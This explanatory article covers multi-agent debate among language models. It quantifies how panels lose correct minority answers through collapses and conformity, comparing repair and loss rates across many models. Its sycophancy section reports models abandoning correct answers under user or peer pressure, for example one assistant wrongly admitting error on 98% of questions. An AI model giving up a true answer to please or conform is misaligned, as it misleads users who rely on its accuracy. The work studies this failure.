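# How Multi-Agent Debate Between Language Models Loses Correct Minority Answers

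## How multi-agent debate works and how it can lose a correct answer

Multi-agent debate is a technique for getting more accurate answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several models answer the same question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own, and vote. This takes several times as much computation as asking one model once, but people use it in the hope that one model will notice another's mistake. Sometimes, though, a model that had the right answer abandons it after reading the others' answers, and the group settles on a wrong one.

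Each model instance in a debate is an agent. The agents working on one question form a panel, which is homogeneous if they are all copies of one model and mixed otherwise. Copies of one model can still disagree because a language model picks its words partly at random, and different words lead to different reasoning.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) also uses the word "debate", but for an older proposal in which two agents play a zero-sum game to convince a human judge, and an agent that switches its argument loses. In the cooperative debate described here, the agents do not compete, the question has a known right answer, and agents are meant to switch to better answers.

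### The protocol

Most experiments follow a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), and *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) still describes it as the standard recipe. It goes like this:

1. At round 0 each agent receives the question and nothing from its peers. It writes an answer with its reasoning.
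2. In the first debate round each agent receives the question again, along with its own earlier response and the responses of the other agents, reasoning included.
3. All the agents answer again at the same time. Each one reacts to what its peers wrote in the previous round, never to what they are writing now.
4. The panel repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The answer that most agents give in the last round becomes the panel's answer.

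Panels are small. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used three agents and two debate rounds, while Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, used five agents in their main comparison and up to five rounds. In words, the formula that Wynn and colleagues give for a debate round is:

> agent i's response at round t ~ model i (prompt, question, peers' responses at round t − 1, agent i's own response at round t − 1)

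The "~" means "is a random draw from". Apart from the randomness of the draw, only the text inside those brackets can change an agent's answer. That text includes no hint of the correct answer and no record of how reliable each peer has been, so an agent can judge whether an argument is sound only by reading it.

The wording of the prompt may also matter. Wynn and colleagues, following Du and colleagues, show each agent its peers' solutions, describe the reasoning in them as "additional advice", and ask the agent to examine all the solutions, including its own, and give "an updated answer". They don't ask it to look for errors or warn it that its peers may be wrong, and asking for an updated answer arguably encourages the agent slightly to change its answer.

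The majority answer at round 0 is the initial vote. A user could stop there and skip the discussion, so debate should be compared against this vote. It is a strong baseline, since Choi and colleagues attribute to it most of the gains that others had credited to debate.

### What debate was meant to fix

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that panels of three debating agents, all copies of the GPT-3.5 model that then ran ChatGPT, did better than a single agent on mathematical and factual questions. But they also reported that panels sometimes converged on a wrong answer.

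A second paper from the same month, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), gave a reason why debate should work better than self-reflection. It described a problem called "degeneration of thought", in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects further, even if the answer is wrong. Liang and colleagues put models through five rounds of either self-reflection or debate and judged by hand whether each round contradicted the one before. The models that reflected alone rarely contradicted themselves. The researchers suspected three causes: biases from the training data, resistance to change, and the lack of outside feedback. Debate addresses at least the third, since a second agent provides feedback.

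One of their questions asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around a circle of three times its radius. The answer is 4. The tempting answer, 3, comes from dividing one circumference by the other, which misses the extra turn the circle makes by travelling around the larger one. When the model reflected alone, it rechecked its formula, expressed confidence and stayed at 3, while the debate arrived at 4. On 200 trick questions like this one, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. A majority vote over several separate attempts scored 29.5%, which is 15 fewer correct answers than debate.

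Their debate differed from the standard design, though. One agent argued the affirmative side, another was told to disagree with it, and a third model acted as judge and chose the answer. An agent told to disagree can't easily agree, but agents in the standard protocol have no such instructions, and nothing stops them from agreeing at the first opportunity. In degeneration of thought, models don't change their answers. Debate gets them to do so, but it has no built-in mechanism that makes them change only from wrong to right.

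### Three ways to lose a correct answer

Suppose a straight fence is 60 metres long, with a post at each end and a post every 5 metres in between. Three agents, A, B and C, debate for two rounds how many posts it has. The correct answer is 13. The tempting answer is 12, which comes from dividing 60 by 5 and leaves out the post at the start.

In the successful case, A starts with 13, B and C start with 12, and A persuades them with its point about the first post. B and C each make a wrong-to-correct flip, which means replacing a wrong answer with the correct one. The panel's vote changes from wrong to right, which is called a correction. The table compares this case with three unsuccessful ones.

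| What happens | Round 0 (A, B, C) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Initial vote | Final vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | 13, 12, 12 | 13, 13, 12 | 13, 13, 13 | 12 | 13 |
| A lone correct agent yields | 13, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A correct majority collapses | 13, 13, 12 | 12, 13, 12 | 12, 12, 12 | 13 | 12 |
| A correct agent holds out and loses the vote | 13, 12, 12 | 13, 12, 12 | 13, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 |

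A is the only agent with 13, which makes it the correct minority: the agent or agents holding the correct answer when most of the panel holds a wrong one. In round 1, A reads two responses that both divide 60 by 5, writes that it must have counted a post too many, and changes its answer to 12. This is a correct-to-wrong flip. Comparing only the initial and final votes would show no loss, because the panel was going to answer 12 anyway. But the panel has lost its only correct answer, and with it the chance that A would persuade B or C in round 2. It has also lost the disagreement that could have prompted somebody to check. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* says that, in debate generally, later safeguards need some surviving disagreement to find suspect answers.

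Now suppose A and B start with 13 and C starts with 12. C's response is long and confident, and it includes a false argument that adding one would count the last post twice. In round 1, A accepts this argument and switches to 12, which is enough to turn the vote to two to one for 12. B, now in the minority, switches in round 2. This is a collapse, meaning that the initial majority was correct and the final majority is wrong. The discussion alone caused the error, since a vote at round 0 would have produced 13.

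In the third loss, no agent flips. A starts alone on 13 and stays there, explaining the first post in every round, while B and C go on dividing 60 by 5. The panel returns 12 by two votes to one, even though it had A's correct answer and argument in front of it for two rounds. Counting flips wouldn't detect this loss. Making every agent more stubborn wouldn't prevent it, because that would help B and C keep 12 as well as helping A keep 13.

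*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that includes all three. It counts a "disagreement collapse" whenever a panel starts out divided, with at least one correct agent, and does not finish unanimous on the correct answer. This is much broader than a collapse of the vote, because it includes even a panel that ends two to one in favour of 13 and so answers correctly.

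### Sycophancy as a suspect

When an agent drops a correct answer that has a sound argument behind it, the usually suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is addressing at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants questions, then replied that the answer didn't seem right and asked whether the assistant was sure. The reply contained no argument and no alternative answer, but the assistants often changed their answers, including correct ones. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

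Sharma and colleagues suspected that training was the cause. Developers commonly have people compare two responses, then train the model to produce the kind they pick. In 15,000 such comparisons, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people had picked. The effect was modest, since no single feature of a response changed its chance of being picked by more than about 6%, and people also favored truthful responses.

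A model that gives way to users might also give way to peers, because a peer's answer reaches it as text in its prompt, much as a user's objection does. Du and colleagues remarked that their agents were "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Yao and colleagues define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task in the debate, and they call it a core failure mode. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes the yielding largely to training on human feedback.

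That explanation needs evidence, and recent studies cast some doubt on the part about human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three openly documented models. The models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined human comparisons of responses in three datasets. The preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. Human preferences could still be part of the cause, because the gap was 23.4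 points when users made invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models.

Sycophancy towards users may also not explain why agents defer to their peers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) treats deference to a group as distinct from sycophancy towards a user, and offers training for cooperative behaviour only as a plausible mechanism behind that deference. The experiments in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggest another explanation, that models treat other people's claims as evidence. Models followed the same false claim when it came from a source other than the user. When the user and another source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to side with whichever the prompt presented as more trustworthy, even against the user. Telling a model that the user would see its answer made little difference. If this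 carries over to panels, an agent that gives up a correct answer may be treating its peers' text as evidence rather than trying to please them. Telling agents to be less agreeable might cure flattery, but an agent that mistakes its peers' bad arguments for good evidence would need a better way of judging arguments.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether an incentive would stop agents from abandoning correct answers during debate. Political scientists had found that a cash bonus for correct answers makes partisans more accurate about facts, so the agents were told that each correct answer earned a payoff and that the goal was to maximise it. Correct-to-wrong flips did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. Sycophancy could still be the cause, because a line in a prompt may be too weak to undo a trained habit. But the result is evidence against the idea that agents recognise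 the right answer and need only a reason to stick to it.

Until someone settles the cause, "conformity" is a safer, more neutral word. It means moving to an answer because peers hold it, whether or not they gave a good reason. But an agent that changes its answer may not be conforming. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, an expression of doubt was enough to make models abandon correct answers, even when no other answer was proposed. Some changes in a debate may therefore come merely from the request to answer again. Experimenters can control for this with private revision, in which they ask an agent to reconsider without showing it any peer's answer.

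## Counting correct answers lost against wrong answers repaired

Comparing accuracy before and after a debate shows only the difference between corrections and collapses. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) counted the two separately in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*.

In one test, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debated 200 multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The table sorts the questions by whether the majority was correct at round 0 and at the end.

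| | Final majority correct | Final majority wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial majority correct | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The panel had 152 correct majorities before the discussion (76.0%) and 151 after it (75.5%). The 146 preserved answers count towards both totals and cancel out, which leaves:

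> final accuracy − initial accuracy = (corrections − collapses) / questions

Here that is (5 − 6) / 200, or −0.5 percentage points. A difference of one question in 200 could easily be chance. Eleven majorities changed between right and wrong, but accuracy would have fallen by the same amount if the debate had spoiled one correct answer and changed nothing else.

The same arithmetic applies to a single model that revises its own answer. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses such a case to show how little one can learn from the two accuracies. When GPT-4 reconsidered its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, its score fell from 191 to 183. It had only 9 wrong answers to repair, so the scores are consistent with anything from 0 repaired and 8 spoiled to 9 repaired and 17 spoiled.

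### Where a correct minority appears in the table

The table counts panels, so it doesn't show what happened to individual agents. A panel with a correct minority starts in the row for wrong majorities. Unless the minority persuades the others, the panel counts as unrepaired, along with panels in which no agent ever had the correct answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate these cases. Their formula splits the row for wrong majorities in two:

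> gain over the initial vote = H × R + N × I − V × L

- H is the share of questions on which some agent has the correct answer at round 0 but the majority is wrong. R is the share of those questions that the panel ends up getting right.
- N is the share of questions on which no agent has the correct answer at round 0. I is the share of those that the panel gets right anyway.
- V is the share of questions on which the initial majority is correct. L is the share of those that the panel ends up getting wrong.

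Suppose that 15 of GLM-4.6's 48 wrong majorities included one agent with the correct answer, and that all 5 corrections came from those 15 panels. R would then be one third. In the other 10 panels, one agent would have started with the correct answer but the panel would not have adopted it. Neither the number of collapses nor the change in accuracy would reflect those 10 failures.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, debate improved more on the initial vote where H was larger. This suggests that corrections come largely from agents who had the right answer at the start or found it early, and less often from discoveries made during the discussion. If so, a panel that suppresses correct minority answers also loses most of its chance to repair wrong ones.

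### Why counts and rates can point opposite ways

GLM-4.6 lost 6 of its 152 correct majorities (3.9%) and repaired 5 of its 48 wrong ones (10.4%). A wrong majority was more than twice as likely to be repaired as a correct one was to be lost. The debate still did slightly more harm than good by count, because the panel had about three times as many correct majorities as wrong ones.

Reitich writes the same identity in terms of rates. (*Confidence v.s. Critique*, a 2024 paper on self-correction, had already split accuracy in a similar way.) If p is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and l the share of correct answers lost, then:

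> change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × l

Accuracy rises only if r, the share of wrong answers repaired, is greater than l × p / (1 − p), where l is the share of correct answers lost and p is the initial accuracy. At an initial accuracy of 75%, r must be more than 3 times l. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times l, so a panel that loses more than about 5.3% of its correct answers would become less accurate even if it repaired every wrong one.

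In one of Reitich's own experiments, a Llama 3.2 model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. It repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and lost 114 of its 419 correct ones (27%). Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, even though the repair rate was well above the loss rate, because the model started with far more correct answers than wrong ones.

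Models also seem to make more answers worse than better when they revise alone. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, five models that checked their own work made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to lose.

Counts and rates can also agree that debate helped. Li and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, debate 2,000 questions at low reasoning effort. The panel lost 43 of 1,384 correct majorities (3.1%) and repaired 78 of 488 wrong ones (16.0%). The repair rate was about five times the loss rate, but there were not quite twice as many repairs as losses, so the rates make the benefit look much greater than it was.

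The counts show whether a debate improved accuracy on a given set of questions, but the rates are better for comparing panels that started at different accuracies. A fair report needs both, along with the totals they come from.

### Collapses and corrections in 6,925 debates

Li and colleagues' largest set of counts comes from 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Each panel had three agents, all copies of one model but with different settings for how randomly they picked words. The agents answered at round 0 and then debated for three rounds. A program extracted the chosen letter from each response, so no person or model had to judge the answers.

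The prompt gave agents more reason to stand firm than Wynn and colleagues' prompt did. Agents were to defend their answer unless they found a genuine logical error in their own reasoning, in which case they could change it. The panels still produced 253 collapses. The table gives the results for each of the six models. Where necessary, the numbers of corrections and of correct and wrong majorities are calculated from the reported totals and percentages.

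| Model | Debates | Correct majorities lost | Wrong majorities repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 of 1,094 (10.2%) | 174 of 1,067 (16.3%) | +2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 of 1,016 (8.5%) | 98 of 987 (9.9%) | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 of 979 (5.1%) | 461 of 1,182 (39.0%) | +19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 of 56 (5.4%) | 71 of 144 (49.3%) | +34.0 |
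| GPT-5.4-mini | 200 | 1 of 143 (0.7%) | 10 of 57 (17.5%) | +4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 200 | 1 of 170 (0.6%) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | +0.5 |

Altogether, the panels lost about 7% of their correct majorities and repaired about 24% of their wrong ones. Corrections outnumbered collapses in every row, by 816 to 253 in total, but more than half of the corrections came from Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B had 98 corrections and 86 collapses, a net gain of 12.

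I would be wary of the 34-point gain for Qwen3-8B.

The panel's initial accuracy was only 28%, while the same model, answering alone, got nearly 60% of a different set of MMLU-Pro questions right in the researchers' other tests. Something may have lowered the panel's initial accuracy, in which case part of the gain came from having another try.

The researchers gave each model its own set of questions, often picking ones on which that model had readily changed its answer in earlier tests. They chose the questions without looking at how the debates turned out, so the selection doesn't favour collapses over corrections by design. But it probably makes both more common than they would be on a random sample.

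### How much the collapse rate varies between models

Li and colleagues also compared 14 models from seven families by conditional collapse rate, the share of correct initial majorities that end up wrong. The family averages were 0% for DeepSeek, 0.3% for Google, 1.5% for OpenAI, 2.2% for Anthropic, 8.5% for Meta, 10.2% for Microsoft's Phi and 25.1% for Alibaba's Qwen.

The Qwen figure is misleading. It averages six models, four of which had rates between 22% and 48%. Most of those four models' responses stopped before reaching a final answer, apparently because of a length limit, so the program guessed the answer from whatever letter came last. When the researchers reran the four models with extended reasoning switched off, the rates fell to between 2.4% and 6.5%. With the new rates, the Qwen average falls to about 4%, below both Meta and Phi.

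The Anthropic figure is shaky for a different reason. It rests on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost 2 of 93 correct majorities. Li and colleagues ran a larger test of Claude Haiku 4.5 but left it out of the family comparison because they no longer had some of the required data. Haiku started with 82.2% of its majorities correct, far more than Llama-3.1-8B, and still lost 46 of those 411, or 11.2%, so a capable model can evidently have a high collapse rate. To break even, Haiku would have had to repair 46 of its 89 wrong majorities.

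Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often during debate, with revision rates of 0.705 and 0.726, but Sonnet lost 2.15% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.46%. The revision rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents change their answers for the worse. The size of the gap is uncertain because the models answered different questions and Sonnet lost only two correct majorities, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 7.5% for its loss rate.

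In a later set of four-round debates, four other commercial models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast) each lost at most one of their 145 to 167 correct majorities. Each also repaired only 3 to 7 wrong majorities, partly because it had only 33 to 37 to repair.

### Collapses start early, and mostly in divided panels

In 149 of the 253 collapses (58.9%), the majority first became wrong in round 1, as soon as the agents had read one another's answers. Another 47 collapses began in round 2 and 57 in round 3. A shorter debate would therefore have avoided some collapses, but most would still have happened after a single exchange.

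These proportions mainly describe small models. Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B account for 248 of the 253 collapses. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash account for one each.

Panels that disagree at round 0 are most at risk of losing a correct majority. Li and colleagues tested nine models on 200 questions each and looked only at debates that began with a correct majority. In a random pairing of a debate that collapsed with one that didn't, the collapsed debate started with more disagreement about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. The evidence is thin, since no model had more than seven collapses, but the pattern is easy to explain. One flip can overturn the majority when two of three agents are correct, whereas two agents have to flip when all three are correct, and no peer has given them a wrong answer to copy.

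*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found the same pattern in a panel of three copies of Qwen3-4B. When the agents disagreed at first, incorrect peers swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases. The panel scored 87.04% after debating, below the 87.81% that the model scored alone. Panels that agreed on the correct answer at the start always kept it, because the debate stopped as soon as everyone agreed.

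Disagreement would be a poor warning of collapse, however, because it also comes before corrections. A divided panel may have a correct minority to point out the mistake, which a unanimously wrong panel lacks. Li and colleagues calculated that keeping the initial vote in every debate between the four open models would have prevented all 251 collapses, but also 804 corrections.

### Reasoning models and tied votes

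In a follow-up, Li and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, still lose correct answers in debate and still benefit from their peers. They ran eleven combinations of model, settings and benchmark, seven on MMLU-Pro and four on the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Collapses and corrections occurred in all eleven, and debate produced more correct answers than private revision each time.

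The main study broke ties alphabetically, so a panel that split between A, B and C counted as having voted for A. In the debates whose records the researchers released, about 10% of the majorities depended on this rule, and some apparent collapses and corrections may be due more to the rule than to the discussion. The follow-up instead treated a tied panel as undecided. A tie counted as wrong for accuracy, but not as a wrong majority that the panel could repair.

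This adds a third way for accuracy to change:

> final accuracy − initial accuracy = (corrections + ties that end correct − collapses) / questions

The table shows all three. The numbers of ties that ended correct can be calculated from the other figures. Ties include the occasional panel in which no agent gave a readable answer.

| Benchmark and model | Correct majorities lost | Wrong majorities repaired | Initial ties that ended correct | Accuracy before and after |
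| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 18 of 656 | 16 of 317 | 8 of 27 | 65.6%, 66.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 15 of 716 | 17 of 264 | 7 of 20 | 71.6%, 72.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B | 24 of 737 | 17 of 241 | 8 of 22 | 73.7%, 73.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 9 of 754 | 7 of 212 | 11 of 34 | 75.4%, 76.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87 of 472 | 42 of 344 | 45 of 184 | 47.2%, 47.2% |
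| MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43 of 1,384 | 78 of 488 | 46 of 128 | 69.2%, 73.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 33 of 1,491 | 49 of 402 | 32 of 107 | 74.6%, 77.0% |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | 6 of 1,256 | 7 of 40 | 11 of 28 | 94.9%, 95.8% |
| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 8 of 1,260 | 6 of 42 | 8 of 22 | 95.2%, 95.6% |
| MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72 of 1,037 | 22 of 80 | 91 of 207 | 78.3%, 81.4% |
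| MATH, gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 7 of 1,155 | 20 of 61 | 58 of 108 | 87.2%, 92.6% |

Collapses outnumber corrections in six of the eleven rows, but accuracy doesn't fall in any of them. The clearest case is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. On MMLU-Pro it lost 87 correct majorities and repaired 42 wrong ones, a net loss of 45. But 184 of its panels were undecided at round 0, and 45 of those ended with a correct majority, which left accuracy unchanged. On MATH it lost 72 and repaired 22, but accuracy rose by 3.1 points because 91 undecided panels ended with a correct majority.

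With three agents, a tie usually means that each gave a different answer, so one of them may well have been right. Turning such a split into a correct majority is a benefit of discussion. But R1-Distill's unchanged 47.2% does not show that it lost 18% of its correct majorities during debate. The follow-up also counted a panel as collapsed if it went from a correct majority to a tie, so in some of the 87 collapses one agent may still have had the correct answer.

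The Qwen3-14B panel on MATH repaired 14.3% of its wrong majorities and lost only 0.6% of its correct ones. Its repair rate was more than 22 times its loss rate, but the panel was so accurate that it had 30 times as many correct majorities as wrong ones, so it still lost more than it repaired.

Raising gpt-oss-20b from low to medium reasoning effort reduced both its loss rate, from 3.1% to 2.2%, and its repair rate, from 16.0% to 12.2%. Its initial accuracy rose by more than 5 points, and debate added 2.4 points at medium effort, compared with about 4 at low effort. Debate had fewer wrong answers to repair at medium effort, and the remaining mistakes were presumably harder to spot. These results cover only one small model at two settings, and the medium-effort run met only a relaxed standard for missing and unfinished answers.

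### Harder questions

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to look up. On 198 of them, a panel of Mistral Small 4 lost 20 of 120 correct majorities and repaired 21 of 78 wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 61.1%, although the majority switched between right and wrong on about a fifth of the questions. On four of the questions counted as initially wrong, the panel had no valid majority at round 0. Excluding them leaves 20 lost and 19 repaired, so even the direction of the net change is uncertain.

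On the same questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 10 of 111 correct majorities and repaired 47 of 87 wrong ones. This seems much better, but 40 panels with no readable majority at round 0 were also counted as wrong. Some of the 47 repairs may therefore be panels that first gave a readable answer later, with no error for a peer to correct. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) warns of this bias because unreadable answers were most common at round 0 in its experiments too. Its comparison of debate with voting excludes any question on which an agent's first or last answer was unreadable.

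The GPQA results also show that the collapse rate depends on both the model and the questions, so a low rate on one benchmark does not guarantee a low rate on harder material. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost none of its correct majorities on MMLU-Pro but 9.0% on GPQA. For Mistral Small 4, the rate after three rounds was 2.9% on MMLU-Pro and 16.7% on GPQA.

### How far the tested models lag behind

Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B, which account for 98% of the collapses, came out between July 2024 and April 2025. The newest models in these counts date from the first half of 2026, and GPT-5.4-mini belongs to a generation that OpenAI launched that March. The counts therefore don't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) lists as released on 3 September, 22 September and 13 October 2026. The three models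 behind most of the collapses are far smaller than these and 16 months to more than two years older.

No one appears to have published counts of collapses and corrections for ordinary debates between models released since September 2026. Debate research in general is slow to adopt new models. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) came out in November 2026, and its most capable models included GPT-4.1, which was by then more than a year and a half old.

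Two studies use newer models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, but neither fills the gap. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had panels debate 50 opinion questions and found that agents ended with the option they had started with in more than 92% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no correct answer to lose, though the result might mean that newer models are harder to sway. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) found that 55 of 232 correct teams switched to a wrong answer and 11 of 232 wrong teams switched to the correct one, but it tested a mixed panel that had read evidence chosen to mislead it.

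Applying the older rates to current models would be risky. The low collapse rates of GPT-5.4-mini and the Gemini models suggest that stronger models lose a smaller share of their correct answers, but the Haiku 4.5 results caution against assuming this. Stronger models also start with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. A panel whose majority is initially correct on 95% of questions, and which loses 1% of those correct majorities, has to repair 19% of its wrong ones to break even. That is a larger share than Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-5.4-mini repaired.

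## What makes an agent abandon a correct answer

A count of correct-to-wrong flips doesn't show what caused them. When agent A gave up 13 in the fence example, it may have switched because of its peers' reasoning, or because their two answers matched, regardless of the reasoning. It might also have got the second attempt wrong without peers. A transcript looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. For instance, hiding the peers' reasoning wouldn't help an agent that changes its answer whenever it is asked to reconsider.

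### Running the same round three ways

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these causes. Five agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on 1,040 of them. That gave the researchers 5,200 agent-question pairs, five for each disputed question. Each agent then answered again in three separate runs, all starting from the same round-0 answer:

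- In private revision, the agent saw the question and its own previous answer.
- In the bare-answer run, it also saw the answers of its four peers.
- In the full-reasoning run, it saw the peers' answers and their reasoning.

All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider the question, and none mentioned a majority or the peers' reliability. The runs were parallel, so the researchers could see how the same agent responded when given less information.

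They then sorted the pairs by the smallest intervention that changed the answer. If an agent changed its answer in private revision, they attributed the change to the request to reconsider, whatever the agent did in the other runs. If it kept its answer in private but switched to a peer's answer in the bare-answer run, they called this "strict conformity". If it kept its answer in both of those runs and switched to a peer's answer only in the full-reasoning run, they attributed the change to the reasoning.

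| What the agent did | Pairs | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed in private revision | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Followed a peer's bare answer | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Followed a peer only when shown reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Kept its answer in all three runs | 1,687 | – | – | – |
| Fits none of these groups | 143 | – | – | – |

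Agents changed 46.85% of their answers after reading their peers', but they also changed 36.98% in a private run, where they saw no peer's answer. Without the private run, an experimenter might have attributed all of the changes to conformity. In 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 pairs that were stable in private, the agent switched to a peer's answer that came without reasoning.

The three groups contain 913 correct-to-wrong flips. Private revision accounts for about half of them (452), bare answers for about a third (295) and reasoning for less than a fifth (166). The request to think again was therefore the most common reason for losing a correct answer in this experiment, but it also corrected 727 wrong answers. Bare answers produced a net gain of 54 correct answers, and the changes that required reasoning produced a net loss of 20.

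The first version of the paper, from June 2026, called conformity predominantly harmful and classed 63.6% of cases as correct-to-wrong. That percentage matches the current counts only if one adds the 316 moves from one wrong answer to another to the 295 losses of a correct answer. The current version, from October, counts these moves separately, and repairs make up 54.2% of the changes between right and wrong (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 57.9%). Repairs were also at least as common as losses for GPT-4o on three other benchmarks and for two other models on two benchmarks, but those samples were too small to rule out an even split.

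### How much agents waver without peers

The 37% figure for GPT-4o depends on the questions and on the wording of the request. It comes from questions that had already divided five copies of the model, which are presumably the ones it is least sure about. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its earlier answers to 198 GPQA questions. It changed 8.8% of them when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The word "reconsider" may suggest that something is wrong with the first answer.

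Some changes of answer are due to chance. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the same GPQA question three times, with no earlier answer in the prompt, two of its answers differed 22.4% of the time on average, even though they had set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero. The rate was only 8.8% when the model answered again with its earlier answer in the prompt, so seeing that answer seems to make it more consistent.

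The effect of seeing its own earlier answer varies by model. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer to factual questions that a model had just answered correctly. The small model Qwen3.5-4B adopted the wrong answer on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when a placeholder hid it. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite effect, adopting the wrong answer on 90% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and 71% when it was hidden.

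In Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o experiment, the prompts included the agent's earlier answer but not its earlier reasoning, while the standard protocol includes both. In the full-reasoning run, an agent with the correct answer therefore read its peers' arguments without its own to compare them with. The experiment may overstate how readily an agent abandons its answer after reading its peers' reasoning in an ordinary debate.

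Other models change their answers in private revision much less or much more often than GPT-4o. On MMLU-Pro questions that had divided their own panels, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers, so seeing them apparently made it more stable. Sorting the pairs one by one avoids the nonsensical result of subtracting the private rate from the peer rate, which would give Qwen3-Plus a conformity of minus 26 percentage points.

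But each agent had only one private run, so the method can count random switching as conformity. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of switching to a particular peer's answer on any attempt, whether or not it sees that answer. It then has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of keeping its own answer in private and switching in the bare-answer run, which would count as conforming even though the peer had no effect. The method can also miss real conformity, because an agent that happened to switch in private might also have followed its peers. The 29.3% is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

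A better baseline is the whole range of answers that a model gives on its own. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) measured this range for six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose between two words to fill a gap in a sentence, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the choices of invented participants, who all picked the word the model had chosen less often on its own.

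With ten participants, the share of the model's answers that matched their word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had often written that word unprompted. If the model had never written the word, the share rose by 30 points when the word was close in meaning to the model's most frequent answer, and not at all when it was far in meaning. These sentences have no single correct answer, so the shifts don't show correct answers being lost. But they are too large to be wavering, and they suggest that current models follow bare answers mostly when the alternative already looked plausible.

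### Many wrong agents had no correct peer

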